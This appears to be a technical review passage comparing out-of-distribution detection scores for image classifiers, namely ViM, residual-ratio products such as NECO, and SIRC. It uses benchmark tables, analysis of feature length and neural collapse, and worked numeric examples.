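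An average over OOD sets can hide large effects in opposite directions. On the pretrained SwinV2-B, ViM and L have almost the same average FPR95, but they differ on every one of the five sets:

| OOD set | L | ViM | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 47.8% | 75.7% | 62.0% |
| NINCO | 38.3% | 50.4% | 31.3% |
| Textures | 50.9% | 35.4% | 28.7% |
| OpenImage-O | 26.3% | 15.4% | 9.7% |
| iNaturalist | 13.9% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

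The residual raises FPR95 by 28 points on SSB-hard and 12 points on NINCO, the near-OOD sets, but lowers it by 11 to 16 points on the three far-OOD sets. Results are similar for a pretrained DeiT3-B, where ViM is 10.5 points worse than L on SSB-hard, about equal on NINCO, and 14 to 41 points better on the far-OOD sets. On a pretrained ConvNeXtV2-B, ViM is never worse than L, though it gains only 0.1 points on SSB-hard.

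Here the network is the same and only the images change, so differences in training can't be the cause. But the five sets differ in more than how close they are to ImageNet. Bitterwolf and colleagues found known objects in 41.6% of a sample from SSB-hard, so even a perfect detector would have an FPR95 of about 40% on it. This contamination can explain why both scores do badly there, but not why ViM does so much worse than L.

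Adding the residual to the logits can hurt detection of near-OOD images. This may be because these images share most of their visual content with the training classes, so their features stay close to the principal subspace. The residual would then add variation to the score without helping to separate near-OOD images from in-distribution ones.

How much this hurts depends on the spread of the residuals. In the normal example used earlier for α, L alone has an FPR95 of 74% and ViM has one of 44%. If residuals had the same distribution on OOD images as on ID images, ViM's FPR95 would be 77%, slightly worse than L's. If they also varied four times as much from image to image, with α still at 4, it would be 88%. If OOD residuals were on average 1 shorter than ID ones, instead of 1 longer, they would cancel the shift in L, and ViM would be no better than chance, with an FPR95 of 95%. A loss as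 large as the one on SSB-hard therefore suggests either that residuals vary a great deal between ID images or that the OOD images have unusually short ones.

### A later comparison that includes the residual

Neither *Mahalanobis++* nor the NINCO study scores the residual alone, so they can't show whether adding the logits helped. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested all three scores, though on smaller images and with a different measure. Their ID data came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 grouped into 20 broad classes, and TinyImageNet. They trained a convolutional network, VGG-13, from scratch with three training methods and fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer, using five random seeds for each combination of network and method.

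They grouped the OOD sets into near, middle and far by their distance from the ID data in a CLIP model's feature space. For each group, they looked for which of 22 scores were statistically indistinguishable from the best one. Their main measure, AUGRC, reflects how many wrong predictions a system makes as it accepts more images. When testing OOD detection, they compared OOD images only with ID images that the classifier labelled correctly.

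On VGG-13, L and MaxLogit were the scores most consistently in the best group for near-OOD images. For more distant images, scores that compare a feature with class prototypes or class boundaries joined or replaced them. ViM was not regularly in the best group at any distance, so adding the residual to L usually brought no advantage on this network. The residual alone reached the best group for some far-OOD sets under one training method, Deep Gamblers, which lets the network abstain.

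With the fine-tuned transformer, by contrast, ViM was in the best group for some near-OOD sets, and both ViM and the residual were in it for far-OOD sets. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, the best group for far-OOD images contained only these two, so ViM had no statistically detectable advantage over the residual alone. For middle distances, a nonlinear version of the residual was in the best group for three of the four ID datasets, and for CIFAR-100 it was the only member.

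Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate the difference to neural collapse, in which features from each class tend to gather around their mean and the class means tend to line up with the classifier's weights. One of their measures of this alignment, which is lower when collapse is stronger, ranged from 0.03 to 0.13 for VGG-13 and from 0.85 to 1.27 for the transformer. Residual-based scores did well where collapse was weak.

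Across their models, differences in collapse correlated with differences in how the scores ranked, with coefficients from 0.37 to 0.70. They did not vary the degree of collapse directly, so they caution that the link may not be causal. The two networks they compare also differ in both architecture and pretraining, so the comparison can't show which of these matters. A study by Krumpl and colleagues, which they summarise, gives better evidence on training because it held the architecture fixed. It compared 21 scores on 56 ResNet-50 classifiers trained in different ways, and no score was best for all of them.

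### Features that are too short or too long

The length of the whole feature vector may also explain ViM's failures. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested detectors on 17 kinds of simple artificial image, such as plain colours and noise, and counted a test as failed if the detector accepted more than 10% of the images. ViM failed several of these tests on at least 21 of the 26 classifiers. On a ConvNeXt, with or without pretraining, it accepted every black, white and grey image, while MSP rejected them all. On a pretrained ViT-B/16, ViM rejected black images but accepted every white one.

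ViM can rate an image as more familiar than a typical training image even when the classifier gives all classes the same probability. Suppose that the biases cancel exactly at the origin o and that an image's feature lies at o. The residual and all the logits are then zero, so L = ln C and the score α r − L is −6.9 with 1,000 classes. A typical training image scores higher, at about zero, because of how ViM sets α.

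This starts as soon as a feature moves towards o. Take a feature whose largest logit and virtual logit are both 15, while the other 999 logits are zero. Its score is almost zero. If it moves to a fifth of its original distance from o, the largest logit and the virtual logit both fall to 3 and L falls to 6.93, so the score falls to −3.93. The drop in L from 15 to 6.93 correctly indicates a less familiar image, but the virtual logit drops by 12, which more than cancels this.

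Müller and Hein found that images with little variation in colour often produce short feature vectors, which causes the Mahalanobis score to misclassify them as in-distribution. They also found that feature lengths in some networks vary far more, both within and between classes, than the Mahalanobis score assumes. On SwinV2-B, images with long features tended to get high OOD scores whether or not they were in-distribution.

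In a direct test of this explanation, artificially lengthening the features of OOD images made the Mahalanobis score detect more of them, and shortening the features made it detect fewer. Dividing every feature by its length lowered the score's average FPR95 on SwinV2-B from 41.6% to 26.7%, and the number of failed tests on artificial images from 10 to 0. On a pretrained ViT-B/16 whose feature lengths were already well behaved, the same step raised FPR95 from 25.7% to 28.3%.

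These tests changed one factor at a time, but they used the Mahalanobis score, not ViM. Feature length should matter for ViM too, because the residual grows in proportion to a feature's distance from o. Results from two ResNet-50 classifiers in the same study fit this idea. With ordinary training, FPR95 was 95.9% for L and 53.1% for ViM. With supervised contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together, it was 47.3% for L and 72.0% for ViM. On the contrastive network, dividing each feature by its length lowered the Mahalanobis score's FPR95 from 95.5% to 44.5%. The same step might help ViM, though it would also change the logits unless the user kept the original ones.

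Fine-tuning can cause similar failures with little effect on accuracy. In their study of transformer training, Müller and Hein fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained ViT-B/16 with two learning rates, which set the size of each training step. For one pair, classification accuracy was 84.5% with the lower rate and 83.9% with the higher one, and the Mahalanobis score's FPR95 on NINCO was 31.9% and 34.1%. On the artificial images, however, its FPR95 was 0.0% with the lower rate and 48.1% with the higher one. For ViM, the learning rate seemed to matter less than the combination of data augmentation and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Müller and Hein suggest that this is because ViM also uses the logits.

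## Scores that multiply a feature ratio by a logit score

The residual in ViM is a length, so it depends on the feature's length as well as its direction. Two later scores instead use the share of a feature's length that lies outside or inside the principal subspace, and they multiply this ratio by a logit score, whereas ViM adds its two terms. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023) developed one of these scores in *Revisit PCA-based technique for Out-of-Distribution Detection* because the ordinary residual had failed on a standard network. *NECO* derives a very similar score from a theory about how features become arranged late in training.

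### Why the plain residual failed on ResNet-50

Guan and colleagues applied ordinary PCA to the features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. They subtracted the training mean μ, kept D = 256 of the 2,048 directions and measured the residual length r_μ(x) = ‖Rᵀ(x − μ)‖. The distribution of residual lengths for ImageNet largely overlapped with those for iNaturalist, Textures, SUN and Places, although they had expected longer residuals on OOD images.

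To find the cause, they split the residual length into two factors:

r_μ(x) = ‖x − μ‖ sin θ(x)

Here θ is the angle between x − μ and its projection onto the principal subspace. As expected, the angle was larger for OOD images on all four sets. But the distance ‖x − μ‖ was smaller for OOD images, which cancelled much of the angle's effect on the residual. For example, a feature at distance 20 from the mean and an angle of 30° has a residual of 10, and so does a feature at distance 16 and an angle of about 39°.

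Guan and colleagues then asked where the difference in distance comes from. The mean squared distance of a set of images from μ is the sum of the variances of the feature's coordinates, plus the squared distance between the set's mean and μ. ResNet-50 sets negative activations to zero, which skews the coordinates, so Guan and colleagues used a skewed normal distribution to bound the variances. Their lower bound on the mean squared distance for ImageNet is 393. Their upper bounds for the OOD sets are 370 for iNaturalist, 335 for SUN, 334 for Places and 388 for Textures.

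The correction for skewness isn't really needed, because the ordinary sample variance is unbiased for skewed data too. But it doesn't undermine the conclusion. It raises the OOD variances by about 45% and doesn't change the ImageNet variances, so the gap should be wider in the uncorrected averages.

They did not explain why OOD features vary less. Liu and Qin (2025), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, suggest that training spreads the familiar classes outwards into a regular arrangement, which leaves their features farther from the origin than those of OOD images. Their detector combines a feature's length with its closeness to the class weight vectors.

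The cancellation does not happen on every network. In the original ViM experiments, the residual alone worked well on all six networks, including a variant of ResNet-50. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also found that a PCA reconstruction error was among the best scores for some near-OOD sets on their fine-tuned transformer.

### Dividing by the feature's length

Guan and colleagues reasoned that quantities on a larger scale tend to vary more, and that earlier work had found ID features to be longer than OOD features. They therefore divided the residual by the length of the feature:

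q(x) = r_μ(x) / ‖x‖

This ratio was smaller for ImageNet than for each OOD set, but the separation was still weak. They combined it with the log-sum-exp score to get

G(x) = (1 − q(x)) L(x)

where a higher value means a more familiar image. They multiplied the two parts to give the ratio more influence and to avoid a coefficient for balancing them. Dividing by ‖x − μ‖ would have given sin θ exactly, the factor that did separate the images, but they report no test of that version.

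A product doesn't remove the question of weights. As long as both factors are positive, G ranks images in the same way as

ln(1 − q(x)) + ln L(x)

which is a sum with equal weights. The score (1 − q)ᵃ L(x) gives a different ranking for each exponent a, so setting a to 1 is as much a choice as ViM's matching of means. The product does remove the dependence on units. If all features and their mean become 100 times as long, q stays the same.

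### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR

On ResNet-50 with ImageNet-1K as ID data, the product had a higher AUROC than L on all four OOD sets, while ViM did so only on Textures:

| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 89.95% | 85.89% | 82.86% | 85.99% | 86.17% | 58.41% |
| ViM | 87.13% | 81.67% | 77.80% | 96.74% | 85.83% | 61.81% |
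| (1 − q) L | 91.09% | 87.55% | 84.00% | 92.59% | 88.81% | 49.50% |

ViM gains almost 11 points over L on Textures but loses 3 to 5 points on each of the other datasets. The product gains less on Textures but doesn't lose points on the others.

Guan and colleagues' headline result is much higher, with an average AUROC of 95.78% and an FPR95 of 18.66%. It uses ReAct in place of plain L, and ReAct is already a strong detector without the ratio. They tested the ratio with four logit scores, including BATS, which restricts features to a typical range before computing L:

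| Logit score | AUROC alone | AUROC with ratio | FPR95 alone | FPR95 with ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 81.99% | 84.60% | 66.95% | 62.71% |
| L | 86.17% | 88.81% | 58.41% | 49.50% |
| BATS | 90.69% | 92.56% | 44.01% | 33.23% |
| ReAct | 92.95% | 95.78% | 31.43% | 18.66% |

AUROC rises by 1.9 to 2.8 points for every logit score. On MobileNet-v2, a smaller convolutional network with 1,280 features and D = 128, the ratio raised the AUROC of L from 84.91% to 87.20%, while ViM reached 77.15%.

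The absolute values are hard to interpret because of the test images. Guan and colleagues used the whole Textures set, including the four kinds of pattern that Wang and colleagues had removed. Bitterwolf and colleagues found known objects in more than half of their Places sample, yet the product with ReAct had an FPR95 of 27.31% on Places. If the two samples are similar, the product rejects many scenes that contain a known object.

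On CIFAR, the choice between ViM and the product depended on the network. These are averages over seven OOD sets:

| ID data and network | D of N | AUROC: L | ViM | (1 − q) L | FPR95: L | ViM | (1 − q) L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet34 | 9 of 512 | 93.85% | 93.56% | 94.88% | 24.71% | 40.62% | 25.19% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 16 of 640 | 93.17% | 95.16% | 94.40% | 25.75% | 21.51% | 24.82% |
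| CIFAR-100, ResNet34 | 49 of 512 | 83.34% | 85.12% | 86.30% | 68.13% | 63.03% | 57.21% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 64 of 640 | 82.88% | 87.37% | 85.00% | 68.55% | 58.43% | 63.00% |

ViM does better than the product on both WideResNets and worse on both ResNet34s. In Guan and colleagues' summary table, their method does better than ViM in all four cases, but those results combine the ratio with ReAct or LogitNorm, and LogitNorm requires retraining the classifier.

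They chose D to keep about 90% of what they call the feature signal, which gives a much smaller subspace than the 1,000 directions ViM uses on ResNet-50. Performance fell slowly as D shrank, and the method still worked well when the subspace kept 70% of the signal.

### Scaling features to unit length first

In *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2024) moved the division earlier. They scaled every feature to length one and subtracted the mean of the scaled training features before finding a principal subspace and measuring residuals. Multiplying a feature by a positive number therefore doesn't change this score, but it can change q. Guan and colleagues subtract μ before dividing, so μ has a larger effect on q when the feature is short.

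Without a logit score, this residual averaged 83.86% AUROC on the same ResNet-50 and OOD sets, with 98.29% on Textures but only 73.83% on Places. On a ResNet-50 with supervised contrastive training, it reached 92.24%, compared with 90.36% for L. This agrees with the finding in *Mahalanobis++* that dividing by length helps a great deal on such a network.

Fang and colleagues also tried a nonlinear version. It passes each unit-length feature through 4,096 cosines of random projections, which approximate a Gaussian measure of similarity, and applies PCA to the result. They then used each residual in Guan and colleagues' product:

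| Residual in the product | AUROC with L | FPR95 with L | AUROC with ReAct | FPR95 with ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues' ratio q | 88.81% | 49.50% | 95.78% | 18.66% |
| Unit-length features | 89.42% | 47.02% | 95.49% | 19.73% |
| Unit length, then nonlinear map | 92.61% | 32.65% | 95.98% | 17.68% |

Dividing first or last makes little difference here. The nonlinear map helps much more when the logit score is L, but with ReAct it adds only 0.2 points of AUROC. The map also has settings that need careful tuning, a limitation Fang and colleagues acknowledge.

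### Neural collapse and the NECO score

*NECO* builds on neural collapse, a pattern that appears when training continues after the network classifies its training images correctly. The features of each class contract towards their mean. The class means, measured from the overall mean, approach equal lengths and equal angles between them. In the ideal case, the means of C classes are the corners of a regular simplex, which occupies C − 1 dimensions, such as a triangle for three classes or a tetrahedron for four.

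The paper adds a claim about unfamiliar images, that the mean OOD feature becomes perpendicular to every class mean as training proceeds. Projecting a feature onto the subspace of the class means should then leave little of an OOD feature and most of a familiar one. With P as the matrix of the D leading principal directions, the share of the length that remains is

k(x) = ‖Pᵀx‖ / ‖x‖

and the full NECO score is k(x) MaxLogit(x). To use it, one fits PCA to the training features, computes k and the largest logit for each new image, and accepts the image if their product exceeds a threshold.

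To test the claim, *NECO* tracks the average absolute cosine between the class means and the OOD mean while training a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10. The cosine fell to low values on both networks and was lower on the transformer. On a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the cosine was at most about 0.2 before fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K and fell only slightly afterwards, so most of the effect in that model came from pretraining. ResNet-18 may have higher values because its features can't be negative, and two vectors without negative coordinates are perpendicular only if no coordinate is positive in both.

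Even exact orthogonality would not be enough for detection, because it concerns only the mean of the OOD features. Suppose the principal subspace is the plane of the first two coordinates and OOD features lie at (3, 0, 1) and (−3, 0, 1). Their mean, (0, 0, 1), is perpendicular to the plane, yet each feature has a kept share of 0.95. *NECO* proves that the kept share of the OOD mean is zero under ideal collapse, but acknowledges that this does not extend to every OOD image.

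The proof also relies on a false lemma, which states that PCA projections preserve right angles. For example, the perpendicular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same projection onto the first axis. The theorem holds without the lemma, since a vector perpendicular to every class mean has zero projection onto the span of those means.

### NECO with and without MaxLogit

*NECO* gives several reasons for multiplying by MaxLogit. The kept share needs calibration for transformers, whose last-layer inputs are harder to interpret as features, and MaxLogit adds information about classes. MaxLogit should also help when there are more classes than feature dimensions. For example, a simplex with one corner for each of 1,000 classes needs 999 dimensions, but ViT-B/16 has only 768.

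An appendix compares the score with and without MaxLogit. The averages below cover ImageNet-O, Textures, iNaturalist, SUN and Places:

| Network | AUROC: MaxLogit | Kept share | Product | ViM | FPR95: MaxLogit | Kept share | Product | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 92.99% | 91.51% | 94.05% | 93.56% | 33.13% | 33.77% | 27.51% | 29.46% |
| SwinV2 | 76.75% | 78.31% | 80.56% | 77.29% | 67.18% | 62.38% | 59.19% | 69.82% |
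| DeiT | 75.86% | 60.10% | 77.44% | 79.13% | 67.52% | 88.76% | 63.90% | 81.83% |
| ResNet-50 | 69.54% | 71.85% | 78.89% | 74.31% | 78.15% | 84.83% | 71.36% | 76.59% |

The product beats both of its parts on every network, in both AUROC and FPR95. It also has a higher average AUROC than ViM on three of the four networks and a lower average FPR95 on all four. On DeiT, the kept share alone is a poor detector. *NECO* suggests that DeiT's training, in which the network also learns from another model's outputs, may hinder collapse.

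These comparisons favour NECO because it uses a separate D for each OOD set, chosen to give the lowest FPR95 on that set, while ViM used one D per network. On ViT-B/16, NECO's D ranges from 140 to 490, and tuning alone might account for its half-point AUROC lead over ViM.

Tuning D also affects the comparison with MaxLogit. On DeiT, the best D was 710 for SUN and 730 for Places, out of 768 directions. When almost every direction is kept, the ratio is close to 1 for most images, and the product improved on MaxLogit's AUROC by less than one point on each set. At D = N the product is exactly MaxLogit, so a search that includes values near N can hardly do much worse than MaxLogit on the images used for tuning. The paper reports that performance is fairly stable once D is large enough, and suggests keeping 90% of the variance when a single value is needed.

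The ResNet-50 results in *NECO* can't be compared with those of Guan and colleagues. On iNaturalist, L has an AUROC of 50.85% in *NECO* and 89.95% in their paper, so the two papers probably used networks that were trained differently.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier independently tested NECO and other scores on smaller images. On VGG-13, NECO was among the scores that most often reached the best group, behind L and two scores based on class prototypes and boundaries. On their fine-tuned transformer, ViM and other residual-based scores led. *NECO* reports its best results on ViT-B/16 and suggests that this network may be more collapsed than the others, but by one measure the transformer that Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested was much less collapsed than VGG-13. They also note that collapse often appears in training features but not in test features, which are the ones a detector has to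 work on.

Harun and colleagues, as summarised by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, controlled the degree of collapse during training and found that stronger collapse improved OOD detection, which is some evidence that collapse plays a causal role.

### How the two ratios are related

For any origin o, the parts of x − o inside and outside the principal subspace are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras

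‖Pᵀ(x − o)‖² + ‖Rᵀ(x − o)‖² = ‖x − o‖²

Dividing by the right-hand side shows that the squared kept share, cos² θ, and the squared discarded share, sin² θ, add up to one. Either share determines the other, so measuring the share inside the subspace adds no information once the share outside is known.

The published formulas don't quite satisfy this identity. Guan and colleagues measure the residual from μ but the feature's length from zero, while *NECO* measures both lengths in its formula's ratio from zero. Even with the same principal directions, q² + k² would equal 1 for every image only if μ had no component outside the principal subspace.

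*NECO*'s pseudocode introduces another difference. It passes the feature through a fitted PCA model and divides the length of the result by the length of the raw feature. Standard PCA software subtracts the mean before projecting, and in that case

q² + k² = ‖x − μ‖² / ‖x‖²

which can be above or below 1.

The mismatch matters most when D is small. In the earlier example, the training mean is (10, 0, 0) and PCA about the mean keeps only the second coordinate at D = 1. By *NECO*'s formula, an image at the training mean has a kept share of zero, so its score is zero whatever its logits. For an input at (4, 0, 0), Guan and colleagues' residual is 6 and the feature's length is 4, so q = 1.5 and 1 − q is negative. A higher L would then make the image look less familiar. Dividing by ‖x − μ‖ instead would prevent this, because q would be a true sine and couldn't exceed 1. With D = 2, the subspace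 includes the direction of the mean and both problems disappear.

Even when the identity holds, the two products weight the ratio differently. Raising q from 0.2 to 0.3 reduces Guan and colleagues' factor, 1 − q, by 12.5%, but reduces *NECO*'s factor, the kept share √(1 − q²), by only 2.6%. A small change in q has (1 + q)/q times as much relative effect on the first factor as on the second. For images with short residuals, MaxLogit therefore largely determines the NECO score.

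### One input under three scores

Input B from the earlier three-coordinate example has the feature (4, 1, 0.8), logits 8 and 2, and L = 8.00. The principal subspace is the plane of the first two coordinates, and α is 16. Suppose the training mean lies in that plane, so all three methods compute the same residual, 0.8.

The feature's length is √(16 + 1 + 0.64) = 4.2, so q = 0.8 / 4.2 = 0.190. Guan and colleagues' score is (1 − 0.190) × 8.00 = 6.48. The part of the feature inside the plane has length √17 = 4.123, so the kept share is 4.123 / 4.2 = 0.982 and the NECO score is 0.982 × 8 = 7.85. The squares of q and the kept share, 0.036 and 0.964, add up to one. The ViM score is 16 × 0.8 − 8.00 = 4.80.

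The same calculation for inputs A and C gives:

| Input | Feature | q | k | (1 − q) L | k × MaxLogit | ViM, α r − L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1, 0.4) | 0.097 | 0.995 | 7.23 | 7.96 | −1.60 |
| B | (4, 1, 0.8) | 0.190 | 0.982 | 6.48 | 7.85 | 4.80 |
| C | (1.5, 1.5, 0.4) | 0.185 | 0.983 | 3.01 | 2.95 | 2.71 |

A higher value means a more familiar input under the two products and a less familiar one under ViM. The least familiar input is B under ViM but C, whose logits are much lower, under both products. Doubling the residual from A to B lowers Guan and colleagues' score by 10% and NECO by just over 1%.

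In Guan and colleagues' product, the ratio has a larger effect when the classifier is more confident. An increase of 0.1 in q lowers the score by 1.6 if L is 16 and by 0.4 if L is 4. This makes some sense, because the logits alone can't detect a confidently misclassified image. In ViM, a longer residual has the same effect at every value of L.

Products also handle short features better than ViM does. In the earlier example, a feature moved to a fifth of its distance from the origin, and ViM rated the image as more familiar because the feature's residual shrank too. If the zero point serves as the origin and μ lies in the principal subspace, this move doesn't change q or k. Guan and colleagues' score then falls by more than half, as L does, and NECO's score falls by four fifths, as MaxLogit does, so both correctly rate the image as less familiar.

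### Dependence on the zero point of the logits

Adding the same number to every logit can alter a product's ranking, much as it alters ViM's through α. With a shift of c, Guan and colleagues' score becomes

(1 − q(x)) L(x) + c (1 − q(x))

For large positive c, the ranking depends almost entirely on the ratio. An input at (3, 1, 0.1) with logits 6 and 2 scores 5.83, so it ranks as less familiar than B, which scores 6.48. Adding 10 to every logit reverses the order, with the input scoring 15.51 and B scoring 14.57. Under NECO, reversing the same pair would take a shift of more than 100, because its ratio varies so little.

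Negative shifts are worse because they can erase or reverse the difference between A and B. Subtracting 8 from both logits makes MaxLogit zero for both inputs, so their NECO scores are both zero despite their different residuals. Subtracting 10 makes the logits −2 and −8. The NECO scores are then −1.99 for A and −1.96 for B, and Guan and colleagues' scores are −1.80 and −1.62. Both scores are now higher for B, which marks it as more familiar than A even though the inputs have the same logits and B's residual is twice as long.

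ViM reverses the role of the residual for every image, but only if the mean maximum logit over the training images is negative. A product score reverses it for each image whose own logit score is negative. Many of these low-logit images are likely to be OOD.

As with a negative α, ordinary softmax training makes such a reversal unlikely, but a sigmoid loss does not. L has a larger safety margin than MaxLogit because, when an image's logits average zero, L is at least ln C (6.9 for 1,000 classes), while MaxLogit can be close to zero.

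Standardising the logit score removes the dependence on the zero point in a sum, but it would make a product less reliable, because subtracting the mean of L would make the score negative for many familiar images. It would be safer to subtract each image's own average logit before computing L or MaxLogit. Any shift shared by all of an image's logits would then cancel, L would be at least ln C, and MaxLogit would never be negative.

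## Limiting the harm of an uninformative residual

In ViM, a change in the residual always changes the score, even for kinds of images on which the residual is uninformative. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, proposed Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC), a rule in which the residual has little effect on the score unless it is abnormally long. They designed SIRC for a task on which ViM does badly.

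### Rejecting wrong predictions as well

The task is selective classification with OOD data. The system receives a mixture of ID and OOD images and should accept only the ID images that the classifier labels correctly. Unlike ordinary OOD detection, this task doesn't penalize rejecting an ID image that the classifier would have mislabeled.

A score can be good at OOD detection and poor at this task. Xia and Bouganis trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-200, a subset of 200 ImageNet classes, and it mislabels about 19 of every 100 ID images. An OOD detector that accepts 95 of those 100 images must accept at least 14 wrong predictions. MSP tends to be low for wrong predictions, so accepting them requires a low threshold, which also accepts OOD images. A score that ranks wrong predictions nearly as high as correct ones can use a stricter threshold, which makes it look like a better OOD detector.

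The log-sum-exp score L(x) benefits in this way. It separates iNaturalist from the ID images better than MSP does. But when both thresholds accept 95% of the *correct* predictions, the two scores accept nearly the same share of iNaturalist images, 31.70% for L and 33.21% for MSP. L also accepts 69.79% of the wrong predictions, compared with 52.13% for MSP.

The residual makes it harder to separate wrong from correct in-distribution predictions. Its AUROC for this task is 47.59%, slightly below chance, and ViM accepts 78.13% of the wrong predictions.

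### SIRC's formula

SIRC starts from a primary score S₁ that is good at finding wrong predictions and has a known maximum. Xia and Bouganis use either MSP, whose maximum is 1, or the negative of the softmax entropy, −Σ p_c ln p_c, whose maximum is 0. The secondary score S₂ comes from the feature and should be lower for OOD images. One option is the negative residual, −r(x), and another is the sum of the feature's absolute values. The combined score, which is higher for images the system should accept, is

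SIRC(x) = −(S₁max − S₁) (1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a)))

The constants come from the mean and standard deviation of S₂ on ID data:

a = mean(S₂) − 3 sd(S₂) and b = 1 / sd(S₂)

With MSP and the residual, the formula becomes simpler. Let z(x) = (r(x) − mean(r)) / sd(r), the number of standard deviations by which an image's residual exceeds the ID average. The negative of SIRC, which is higher for images the system should reject, is then

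U(x) = (1 − MSP(x)) (1 + exp(z(x) − 3))

The first factor measures the classifier's uncertainty about its prediction, and the second multiplies that uncertainty by an amount that depends on the length of the residual. The multiplier is 1.05 for an average residual, 2 at three standard deviations above the average and 21 at six. It never falls below 1, so an unusually short residual can lower U by at most 5% compared with an average one.

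If the system rejects images with U above 0.2, the confidence it requires depends on the residual as follows:

| Residual, in standard deviations from the mean | Multiplier | Lowest MSP accepted |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1.002 | 0.800 |
| 0 | 1.05 | 0.810 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.900 |
| 5 | 8.4 | 0.976 |
| 7 | 55.6 | 0.996 |

Taking logarithms shows how SIRC differs from a plain weighted sum:

ln U(x) = ln(1 − MSP(x)) + ln(1 + exp(z(x) − 3))

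The last term is nearly flat when z is well below 3 and rises almost linearly when z is well above 3. SIRC therefore adds the residual to a logit-based score, as ViM does, but flattens the residual's effect within its normal range.

Multiplying all residuals by a constant, or adding a constant to them, leaves z unchanged. Adding the same constant to every logit does not change MSP or entropy. Unlike ViM and the product scores, SIRC therefore does not depend on the logits' zero point, provided that the origin used for the residual stays fixed.

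### Three inputs under SIRC and ViM

The three-coordinate classifier from the earlier examples has a mean residual of 0.5 and α = 16. Suppose that the residual's standard deviation is 0.1, and consider three inputs:

| Input | Feature | Logits | MSP | z | U (SIRC) | α r − L (ViM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, normal residual | (4, 1, 0.5) | 8, 2 | 0.998 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.00 |
| Confident, extreme residual | (4, 1, 1.4) | 8, 2 | 0.998 | 9 | 1.00 | 14.40 |
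| Unconfident, small residual | (2, 2, 0.2) | 4, 4 | 0.50 | −3 | 0.50 | −1.49 |

Both scores would reject the input with the extreme residual first. They rank the unconfident input, which has equal logits for the two classes, differently. ViM ranks it as the most familiar of the three because its small residual outweighs its low logits. With an average residual, its ViM score would be 3.31, and it would rank as less familiar than the first input.

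ViM's score may be appropriate for OOD detection alone, since the input could be an ordinary image near the boundary between two classes. But the classifier's label is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, so a system that needs to make correct predictions should reject the input. Under SIRC, shortening the residual from 0.5 to 0.2 lowers U only from 0.52 to 0.50, so the input remains far more doubtful than the first.

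### Results on ImageNet-200

Xia and Bouganis trained three convolutional networks on ImageNet-200, five times each, and tested them on nine OOD sets. The sets include Near-ImageNet-200, which contains similar classes from the rest of ImageNet, and Caltech-45, which contains 45 other object classes. Colorectal contains microscope images of bowel cancer tissue, Colonoscopy contains video frames, and Noise contains images of random pixels.

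The results below are for ResNet-50. FPR95 is the share of unwanted images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of correct ID predictions. SIRC here combines entropy with the residual.

| Images to reject | AUROC: residual | FPR95: Entropy | SIRC | L | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong ID predictions | 47.59% | 54.05% | 54.01% | 69.79% | 78.13% |
| Near-ImageNet-200 | 44.30% | 58.47% | 58.93% | 68.70% | 80.30% |
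| Caltech-45 | 47.76% | 37.20% | 36.76% | 38.62% | 54.70% |
| OpenImage-O | 59.65% | 40.10% | 36.36% | 46.28% | 43.84% |
| iNaturalist | 40.07% | 28.01% | 28.51% | 31.70% | 56.97% |
| Textures | 82.84% | 30.79% | 15.70% | 22.50% | 7.62% |
| Colonoscopy | 38.09% | 17.55% | 18.10% | 14.19% | 44.55% |
| Colorectal | 53.93% | 23.43% | 20.42% | 5.00% | 8.84% |
| Noise | 91.31% | 51.63% | 4.89% | 29.05% | 0.31% |
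| ImageNet-O | 68.04% | 57.02% | 50.81% | 61.86% | 46.15% |
| Average of the OOD sets | 58.45% | 38.24% | 30.05% | 35.32% | 38.14% |

The colonoscopy frames tend to have shorter residuals than correctly classified ID images, so the residual has an AUROC of only 38.09%. ViM scores inputs with short residuals as more likely to be ID, and it accepts 30 percentage points more of the frames than L does. SIRC accepts only 0.55 points more than entropy alone, and its MSP version does 0.79 points worse than MSP alone. The frames come from just 30 videos, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent images would, but ViM does similarly badly on iNaturalist.

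SIRC is never more than 0.6 points worse than entropy in this table, and it lowers the average by 8.2 points. However, nearly two thirds of that gain comes from Noise. Over the other eight sets, the average improvement is 3.4 points.

The best score also depends on how common OOD images are and how heavily each kind of mistake is penalized. Xia and Bouganis varied both and found that MSP did best when wrong ID predictions accounted for most of the total penalty. In the other settings, SIRC with entropy and the residual improved on MSP most consistently. ViM did well on textures, medical images and noise when OOD images were common. On the four sets of more ordinary photographs (Near-ImageNet-200, Caltech-45, OpenImage-O and iNaturalist), it was always worse than MSP.

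### What SIRC gives up

SIRC makes less use of the residual when it is informative. On ResNet-50, ViM accepts about half as many Textures images as SIRC and less than half as many Colorectal images. The loss can be larger on BiT, where the residual is stronger. These are FPR95 values for a BiT trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes:

| OOD set | Entropy | SIRC | Residual | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
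| Textures | 54.92% | 10.19% | 10.99% | 3.39% |
| ImageNet-O | 90.10% | 77.70% | 66.20% | 55.55% |
| OpenImage-O | 54.09% | 40.20% | 68.38% | 41.79% |
| iNaturalist | 38.97% | 33.51% | 80.65% | 47.40% |

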